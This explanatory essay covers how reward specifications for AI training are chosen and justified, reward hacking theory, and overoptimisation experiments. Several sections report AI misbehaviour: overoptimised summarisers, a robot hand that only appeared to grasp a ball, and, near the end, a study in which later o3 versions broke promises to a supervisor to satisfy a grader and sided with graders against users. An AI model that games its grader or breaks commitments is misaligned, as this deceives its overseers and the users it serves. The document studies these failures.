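Human judgement can constitute what is good, so that nothing apart from someone's verdict makes a summary succeed. It can be evidence of something that was true before anyone gave a verdict, as when a doctor notices a wrong dose. It can also select which good the system should serve, as when the hospital decides to reward attendance at the second scan and not, say, a fall in the number of worried phone calls. The patient's summary depends on judgement in different ways for different aims:

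| What the hospital rewards | Does success consist in someone's judgement? | Does the hospital need judgement as evidence? | Did somebody select the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses that match the report | No | No, a program can compare them | Yes |
| No omission that leads to harm | No | Yes, until records show what happened | Yes |
| A tone the patient finds comforting | Yes, the patient's | Only if someone else has to predict the patient's reaction | Yes |

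Whether an output succeeds can be independent of human judgement, and sometimes the measurement of success can be too. The choice of aim still depends on human judgement because people adopt specifications, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. A climber's chosen route can end at a cliff whether or not the climber believes the cliff is there. Philosophers disagree about whether any fact could similarly make the choice of an aim mistaken, regardless of what people believe.

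What raters are supposed to do depends on what makes a specification correct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for them. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or have authority to decide as representatives of the public. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. This makes sense if raters extend the researchers' judgement, but it would defeat the purpose of having them represent the public. Coyne calls the choice of role "effectively a metaethical question", meaning that it depends on what, if anything, makes evaluative claims true.

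There are four main accounts of what that could be. They differ over what it means for a rater to be wrong:

| Account | A summary is good if | A rater errs by | Feedback serves as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual preferences | the people it serves prefer it | misreporting their own preference or mispredicting someone else's | a sample of the preferences that count |
| Informed preferences | those people would prefer it if they knew more and had thought it over | choosing what they would reject after learning more | evidence of a verdict that nobody has yet given |
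| Evaluative facts | it is good, whatever anyone thinks | holding a false belief about what is good, perhaps along with everyone else | evidence, much as a measurement is |
| Agreed norms | it meets standards for its role that the people affected could accept | misapplying the standards, or judging by personal taste instead | evidence of how the standards apply, and a say in what they should be |

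### Actual preferences

The idea that preferences are a quantity to maximise is much older than computers. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it to advice in the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 to consider both how good or bad an outcome would be and how likely it was. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey put such ideas into mathematical form in an essay published in 1931.

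In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about choices between gambles. They assumed that a person can rank any two gambles, that the rankings never go round in a circle, that they vary smoothly with the probabilities, and that mixing the same third outcome into both gambles does not reverse them. One can then give each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that the person prefers gamble p to gamble q exactly when

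$$\sum_x p(x)\,u(x) > \sum_x q(x)\,u(x)$$

On a scale where the worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, a middling outcome has a utility of 0.8 if a patient is indifferent between having it for certain and taking an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. Choices between gambles show how strong a preference is. A doctor who compares two summaries is not choosing between gambles, so the theorem does not by itself justify treating a reward model's scores as utilities.

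Reinforcement learning brought in further assumptions from control engineering, where a reward is a fixed function and success is usually well defined, such as completing a movement with the least energy. Lambert and colleagues list the assumptions that preference training inherited from the two traditions, including that preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, that a higher score means better behaviour, and that a best solution exists. Developers also assume that pairwise comparisons can stand in for human values, and that changes in preferences across time and context do little harm. Ambiguous vocabulary makes some of these assumptions harder to notice. Lambert points out that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning and a moral principle in discussions of alignment, and that papers on human feedback do not always separate the two senses.

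An inherited assumption can still be correct, and people did prefer InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. But the assumption that people can rank any two options is doubtful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither. This differs from indifference, because a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice for someone who was indifferent, and for many people it would not. Giving each option a single score cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If a rater must choose between two such options, the data will record a preference that the rater does not have.

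Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people trade one value against another in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, and that a single score is reasonable there. Their deeper objection is to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons, so a record of someone's choices without the reasons is a poor guide to what that person would want in a new situation.

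The main attraction of relying on people's actual preferences is that nobody gets to overrule them about their own lives. This is much less reassuring when the system can affect what people prefer.

### Preferences that training or persuasion has changed

Suppose a patient wants plain facts, and the hospital's AI assistant provides them 70 per cent of the time. If months of soothing messages lead the patient to want only reassurance, the assistant may satisfy that new wish 95 per cent of the time, because reassurance is easier to write. The assistant has improved if it is judged by what the patient prefers at each moment.

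Judging the assistant by the patient's original preferences instead would be wrong for another patient who starts with the same wish for plain facts, reads a good deal about lung disease, and decides after some thought that the details are not worth the worry. The two patients start with the same preferences and end with the same new ones. They differ only in how they got from one to the other, and neither set of preferences determines which change should count.

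A defender of actual preferences can reply that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. Most people don't want to be manipulated, so an assistant that manipulates them frustrates a preference they already have. This reply handles many cases, but sufficiently good persuasion could change that preference too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise an older problem, from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, that people who have adapted to oppressive circumstances can want little because little is available, even if nobody has manipulated them. Discounting such preferences requires a standard for good and bad influences, which the theory was meant to avoid.

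This is a practical problem for training. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes people and AI systems as shaping each other over time, and cites research in which working with AI changed people's self-confidence and how they communicated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a model trained on preferences follows a fixed snapshot of them while its users and the world keep changing. Developers could update the snapshot continually from users' feedback, but the system would then also learn from changes in taste that it had caused. An old snapshot at least doesn't reward the system for changing its users.

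### Informed preferences

Many philosophers who want to start from people's attitudes therefore start from an improved version of them. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's situation and has no personal stake. Others start from what each person would want for themselves if they were better informed.

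*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a case in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instruction without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky was looking for a goal that a superintelligent AI could safely pursue on behalf of humanity, and he extended this distinction from one person to everyone. The AI would act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had developed further together.

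Each condition deals with a different fault in people's present wishes. Knowing more would correct Fred's guess about the boxes, and thinking faster would show him better ways of getting what he is after. The hope of becoming a better person matters in a case where Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A wiser Fred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense. The last condition is included because people form their views partly by arguing with one another.

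Yudkowsky also names three ways in which the result might be unusable. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would come to want, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The proposal is "coherent" in that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. This is not a majority vote, since a strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled wish of 60 per cent. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. (Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky reconsiders these rules about agreement and leaves it to humanity's extrapolated wishes whether to adopt them.)

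No one knows how to carry out the full proposal, but hospitals can do a modest version by showing doctors the attendance records and asking them to rate the reassuring summary again. The new ratings are better evidence than the original ones of what the doctors would think on reflection.

But different ways of improving a person may lead to different verdicts. Suppose our patient could learn everything relevant to the spot on the lung. If the patient first meets someone whose cancer a second scan caught early, and then reads about people who had needless operations, the patient may end up wanting every detail, but may want to hear as little as possible after learning the same facts in the opposite order. If both versions of the patient are fully informed, then "what the patient would want if informed" has no single answer, and whoever designs the procedure picks one.

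Yudkowsky replies that the designers' procedure is only a starting point. It would first be used to work out what procedure people would want, and that procedure could then replace it. Where people's wishes diverge unpredictably, the AI should keep options open and wait. This makes the designers' choice matter less, but Yudkowsky writes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and grants that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own criterion.

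It is also hard to know when to trust a verdict that people do not yet share. Yudkowsky thinks that if a person has heard the argument and still disagrees, other people should accept that, because people are too fond of interfering in each other's lives for their own good. But if present-day people could veto anything that shocked them, they might veto moral progress. Many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, including some of the things it got right. Yudkowsky considers a safeguard called a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge would have to distinguish a moral advance from a malfunction, even though both might look horrifying.

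### Evaluative facts

Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, and some extend this to beauty and other kinds of value. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one ugly, and argued that the beautiful one would still be better. If such facts exist, a specification is correct when it matches them. Realism easily explains how a whole society can be wrong about slavery, even those members who would have kept defending it after any amount of reflection.

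Yudkowsky's proposal allows for a single true morality only if some moral argument is so compelling that every open-minded person would accept it. People's extrapolated wishes would then include its conclusion. A realist can answer that a moral truth might be one that no human would ever come to accept. The two accounts differ over this possibility, and no observation of people could show which is right.

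*Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A proof is valid whether a person or a machine produces it, so if moral facts are equally real, people and AI systems have a decent chance of converging on them. The paper does not claim that they will, because what the facts are and how anyone discovers them would remain open questions. It adds that an AI that was a genuine moral agent would follow the facts even if its designers disliked the result.

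The comparison with mathematics also shows where human judgement is still needed. A proof checker is useful because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Suppose a company sold the hospital a device that detects how much emphasis a summary should give to a small risk. To test it, the hospital would have to use cases where it already trusts the answer, and those answers would be human judgements. If the device then gave a surprising answer on a new case, it might have found a moral truth that everyone had missed, or it might be broken. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) calls such a device a "moral microscope" and reports Klincewicz and Frank's warning that, without a reliable way of knowing moral facts, it may mistake a bias for a fact. Building a system on people's attitudes instead of moral facts would not solve this problem, because the system could preserve the same bias as an attitude.

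So realism would remove only one of the three kinds of dependence. What is good would no longer depend on anyone's judgement, but people would still have to recognise it and adopt it as the aim.

A realist can fairly reply that science began in the same position. People first judged thermometers by whether they matched the feeling of hot and cold, and later used them to correct that feeling. Moral inquiry can also correct first impressions, for example by looking for inconsistencies or finding out how a practice affects people. But people came to trust thermometers because the instruments agreed with one another and helped predict when water would boil or metal expand. It is much less clear what a moral detector could predict other than people's moral judgements.

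Even if the facts exist and someone finds them, there may be no way to turn them into a score. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes from this that no set of weights in a specification is correct. That is too strong if it covers every comparison, since a summary with a clumsy opening is plainly better than one with a fatal dose. Berlin's view is also disputed. But training needs a score for every summary, even when there may be no fact about which of two summaries is better. In those cases, people would have to choose the weights themselves.

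### Norms that people could agree on

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles, because people will go on disagreeing about those. Gabriel also distinguishes several things an AI might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests, and favours principles that combine them.

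Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the proposal more specific by tying the principles to a system's role. In the examples from *Positive Alignment* (2026), a tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching and a mediator should be impartial. A general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which for Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, letting the user's values develop without manipulating them, and refusing to harm others.

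They argue that human feedback already works more like this than its usual description suggests. The people who rated InstructGPT's answers judged whether they were helpful, truthful and harmless, not whether they would want those answers for themselves. That is a judgement about whether something is good of its kind. A doctor who finds statistics soothing can still see that a page of them makes a bad summary for a frightened patient. On this view, preferences are evidence about the standard, and a doctor who rated the summary by personal taste would be making a mistake.

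The standards come from agreement among the people they affect. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply this to a model that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy the stories, and adding up their preferences would favour letting the model write them. But copyright holders could reasonably object, and a fair agreement might give them a veto.

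People may not agree on norms, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system can follow the norms people would agree to if they negotiated, even if they never do. If a system affects only its user, different people can have different systems. If it could seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see reason to hope that people will settle on minimum standards to avoid the worst outcomes, which they think is far easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome.

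Agreement on minimum standards is easier, but when the agreement is hypothetical, somebody has to predict what people would accept. That prediction depends on how well informed the imagined negotiators are and how much bargaining power each has, which is much the same difficulty as choosing how to idealise Fred. A realist will add that people can agree on something wrong. If doctors and patients all accepted that hospitals should hide bad news, a summary that hid it would meet the agreed standard. Defenders can reply that patients who understood what they were giving up could reasonably reject such a rule. This helps, but it makes the account depend again on what better-informed people would think.

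Actual agreement also has to come from people with the authority to give it. Coyne argues that a single rater has no authority over what a model should do, but that a representative group might if the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. If a company advertised public participation but overruled raters it disagreed with, it would appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping most of the control.

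### One patient and four accounts

A wrong dose is an error under all four accounts, so the hospital doesn't need to choose between them for much of the summary. The accounts differ on whether the summary should mention the spot on the lung, which is not urgent, when the patient has asked to hear only about urgent matters.

If a correct specification follows the patient's actual preferences, the summary should probably leave out the spot. If it follows their informed preferences, the hospital has to imagine what the patient would want if they knew what they asked not to know, and they may well want the scan. A doctor who is a moral realist will try to work out whether the patient's health matters more here than their wish to be left in peace. People negotiating a norm might let patients decline such news as long as the hospital tells their family doctor, who can arrange the scan.

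Suppose a rater marks the summary that omits the spot as bad. The label could mean that this patient would dislike the summary, that a better-informed patient would, that omitting the spot is wrong, or that it breaks the hospital's rules. Engineers cannot tell which from the label. Coyne finds this ambiguity in InstructGPT's instructions, which asked raters to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless without saying whether to go by company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words.

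Coyne proposes dividing the work by role. People with medical knowledge would check the doses, a representative sample would say what the community finds offensive, and the company could decide the tone. The hospital would still have to combine the answers into one score, and Coyne accepts that this again raises the question of who decides, since designers, experts or the public could set the weights.

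## What happens when a specification is optimised

Suppose the hospital has settled who decides and now has a score for its summaries. The score will be wrong for some of them. These errors may hardly matter while doctors only use the score to check a sample, because a rough measure can still separate a good batch from a bad one. But training favours whatever scores highest, which can include summaries that score highly only because the score is wrong.

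This is the problem behind Goodhart's law, named after an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces that wording to a 1996 essay. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective in the ratings. The saying can't be used to predict when a measure will fail or how badly.

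### When two rewards can come apart

Skalse and colleagues start with the strictest version of the question, which is when improving a policy on a proxy could never make it worse by the true reward. Take two reward functions with expected returns J₁ and J₂, and a set of policies. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

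A proxy reward and the true reward are an unhackable pair if no change from one policy to another raises one reward and lowers the other. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may score two policies equally even when one is better by the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. The owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. The designer considers two simpler rewards:

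| Rooms cleaned | True reward [1, 1, 1] | Proxy [1, 1, 0] | Proxy [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy [1, 1, 0], which gives no reward for the kitchen, is unhackable here. If one set of clean rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it has at least one more of the two rewarded rooms. The kitchen can make up for only one room, so the two sets may tie on the true reward, but their order can't reverse. The proxy [1, 0, 0] is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

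Whether a proxy that ignores differences of degree is hackable also depends on the true values. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

All this assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. A stochastic policy can also choose at random, as language models do when they pick the next word. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy [1, 1, 0] gives the first robot 0.5 and the second 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1. The proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order, so although it looked safe before, it is hackable once stochastic policies are allowed.

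Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value and so ranks nothing. (The paper's abstract mentions only the second case.) The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

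F^π(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later occasions discounted. For the robot, it is the probability of cleaning each room. One can picture each reward as an arrow pointing in the direction that raises its return fastest. If two arrows point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. For [1, 1, 0] and [1, 1, 1], cleaning the attic slightly more often and the kitchen much less often does this. A robot that can adjust its probabilities can make this change, but a robot with only eight fixed cleaning plans may have no plan in that direction.

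Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy does not help either, because the same small changes are possible among them. For any finite list of distinct policies, there are safe proxies that differ from the true reward, but a designer would need to know a good deal about the true reward to find one.

The theorem shows that harm is possible, but not how likely it is. A single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either of them or the loss would be tiny. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but well on the true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward might give no credit for solving climate change, but this hardly matters because the robot will not find a solution while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far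 from a guarantee of hacking". An engineer can conclude that no realistic proxy is safe under all possible training, but needs other evidence to predict which errors training will exploit.

### Selecting for noise

The simplest kind of error is random noise. Suppose a reward model's score for a summary is the summary's true quality X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with quality. Choosing the summary with the highest score then selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the average quality of summaries with a score of x̂ is

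$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The fraction at the end is the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so summaries that score 3 points above average are only 1.5 points better in quality. If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, they are 2.4 points better.

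The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means higher quality on average. This kind of noise makes the score overstate progress, but it can't make the summaries worse. Gao and colleagues infer that when quality falls, the errors must follow some other pattern.

For example, longer summaries in the reward model's training data may have been better because they left less out. The reward model may then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues, using a taxonomy from 2018, call this "extremal" Goodhart and call selection for noise "regressional" Goodhart. In "causal" Goodhart, the rewarded feature accompanies quality without causing it. Well-informed writers may write more, for instance, but padding a summary does not make it better informed. In "adversarial" Goodhart, the system works to manipulate the measure, which Gao and colleagues thought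 the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

So the size of an error matters less than which outputs it affects. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an extreme case, a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is perfect, so choosing by it does no damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that are wrong about different parts of the quality range. If a proxy reverses the order of the best outputs, results look acceptable while the policy stays close to its starting point, then collapse as it moves away. A proxy that ranks the best tenth correctly but misjudges the rest gives results close to the best achievable.

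The familiar pattern of overoptimisation, in which quality rises and then falls as the proxy score keeps rising, is only one possibility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It proves that if the true reward is bounded, its average changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

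### Summaries that people liked less and less

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI made one of the first measurements with language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries. They then trained a series of policies against an early version of the reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the starting model and others moved far from it. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those the posters had written.

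People liked the summaries better after light optimisation. With more optimisation, they liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences. OpenAI's companion post, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, gives an example in which a 28-year-old had asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The overoptimised summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with a plea to change a policy that the 28-year-old never mentioned.

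According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1 per cent of human-written summaries. The reward model seems to have been reliable up to roughly the level of the best human work and unreliable beyond it. The researchers also found that their reward models were biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time.

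ROUGE, a cruder proxy than the reward model, is an automatic score of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. When Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of many summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked earlier and much lower than when they picked by reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57 per cent of comparisons between summaries from the original models, but on only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, for summaries from the models trained on human feedback.

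### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring even one point on such a curve accurately takes many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues wanted whole curves for many reward models, so they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

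They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the gold score, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how fast the score improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back. The values of α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Putting these distances back into the formulas gives the heights:

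| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β, twice the peak distance | e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance |

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values), the peak for best-of-n is at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so the engineers would get the best results by choosing among about 147 responses. They would lose the whole gain only if they chose among about 24 million, so best-of-n overoptimises very slowly. Gao and colleagues proposed their formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, and it later predicted results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold for very small changes to the policy.

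Larger reward models gave better results. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every reward model size and β fell as size increased, so the gold score peaks higher and at a larger d. With α = 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

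Gao and colleagues compared policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold.

At any given KL distance from the initial policy, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but produced no measurable improvement in the gold score. The policy stopped sooner on the same gold-score curve, much as it would have if training had ended early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, so one can't use KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

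These curves show how far one can optimise against a small model that imitates a large one before their scores diverge. The experiment can't detect errors in the large model, or in the human labels it learned from. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from people's comparisons to look as though it were grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those comparisons would have given this behaviour a high score.

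### What later experiments add

The early experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but researchers have since found a similar rise and fall with newer models and other methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation and related methods also get worse when the policy moves far from its starting point, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As a model wrote more solutions to each problem and a reward model chose among them, the share of correct final answers rose and then fell. This is better evidence than scores from a larger reward model, because the correct answers are known. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with rubrics and a weak judge, scores on physicians' criteria also rose and then slipped back.

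Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied short fiction, a task without known answers. They trained a language model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was right for 79 per cent of new pairs, and they used it as their gold standard. They trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its choices, then used each judge to compare a policy's stories while the policy was being trained. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first.

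At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered without reasoning, but the policies trained with them usually wrote worse. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak. The average advantage over all eight was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two in three head-to-head comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. In a separate test, a reasoning judge that was 79.2 per cent accurate trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

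A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. The reasoning may not be the cause, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge by different methods.

Two of their other results agree only partly with the 2022 curves. Larger judges again produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. But relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting model mostly improved the gold rating, which was highest with the weakest penalty they tried. By their standard, even that policy had apparently not been optimised too far.

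The gold model may be an unreliable standard, however. In one of the better runs, 94 per cent of the stories at the policy's peak opened with the same line. The gold model compares stories in pairs, so it doesn't detect this repetition, which someone who read ten of the stories would notice. Raychev and colleagues also had a second, larger judge compare the peak stories from two of the matched settings. In 42 of 80 cases, it preferred the policy trained by the judge that answered at once, a result hardly different from chance. The gold model comes from the same family as the smaller judges and also answers without reasoning, so part of the advantage may come from shared preferences.

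### Errors that help training

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors in the reward make training faster than the true reward would. The errors discussed so far either did harm or made no difference.

This is possible because reinforcement learning raises the probability of an output according to both how good it is and how often the policy already produces it. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, each output y has a preference value, called a logit, that grows at the rate

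$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward.

Suppose the hospital's model writes an excellent summary 1 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 20 per cent of the time, and one of many bad summaries the rest of the time. The true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.62. The excellent summary's logit grows at 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016. The mediocre summary's logit grows at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28, roughly eighteen times as fast. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the excellent summary at first becomes rarer, and the policy may settle on the mediocre one for a long time.

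If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre summary −1 as well, the average falls to −0.98. The mediocre summary's logit then shrinks slightly, the excellent one's grows at about 0.02, and the policy moves directly towards the excellent summary. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is initially rare enough.

According to the same analysis, some scoring errors hardly matter. An output that isn't the best one will generally become less common if it scores below the policy's current average, whatever its exact score. Errors about outputs that the policy almost never produces also have little effect, although the guarantee requires these outputs to be rarer the longer training lasts. The most harmful error is to score a bad output above the best one. Giving a common but bad output a middling score can also do harm, because the policy may get stuck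 producing it.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once, such as beginning with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one from the half-point reward but learned both from the stricter reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. For some pairs, the model learned both instructions from the half-point reward but not from the stricter one.

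The theorems assume a single prompt and a policy much simpler than a neural network. They are best read as explaining how a wrong reward can help, and they don't show that this is common. But they are consistent with Raychev and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy is not enough to predict results. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and, using another reward model as the ground truth, compared the reward models' ranking accuracy with how much the language models improved. Even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors that should do no harm, its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

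### Models that learn what the grader wants

In all the experiments so far, a policy can exploit an error without representing it. The gymnastics summaries became garbled because garbled summaries scored highly. A more capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and then doing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is close to the adversarial case that Gao and colleagues set aside in 2022.

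Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards that behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had reported in March 2026 that explicit reasoning about graders increased while OpenAI trained its o3 model by reinforcement learning. But a model may act on an unstated belief about its grader, or mention the grader and then ignore it. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs about its grader and watched whether the model's behaviour changed.

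Researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies were then given a task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but that they could finish only by breaking the promise.

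The researchers did this with saved versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

When the late version believed that the grader and the leadership wanted different things, it did what it believed the grader wanted. In a second task, which pressured the model to falsify a report, the gap was again small for the early version and large for the late one.

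Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, with four versions of the model and 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. Its behaviour changed much less when two of these others conflicted with each other. This suggests that training increased the grader's influence specifically, rather than the influence of every authority the documents described.

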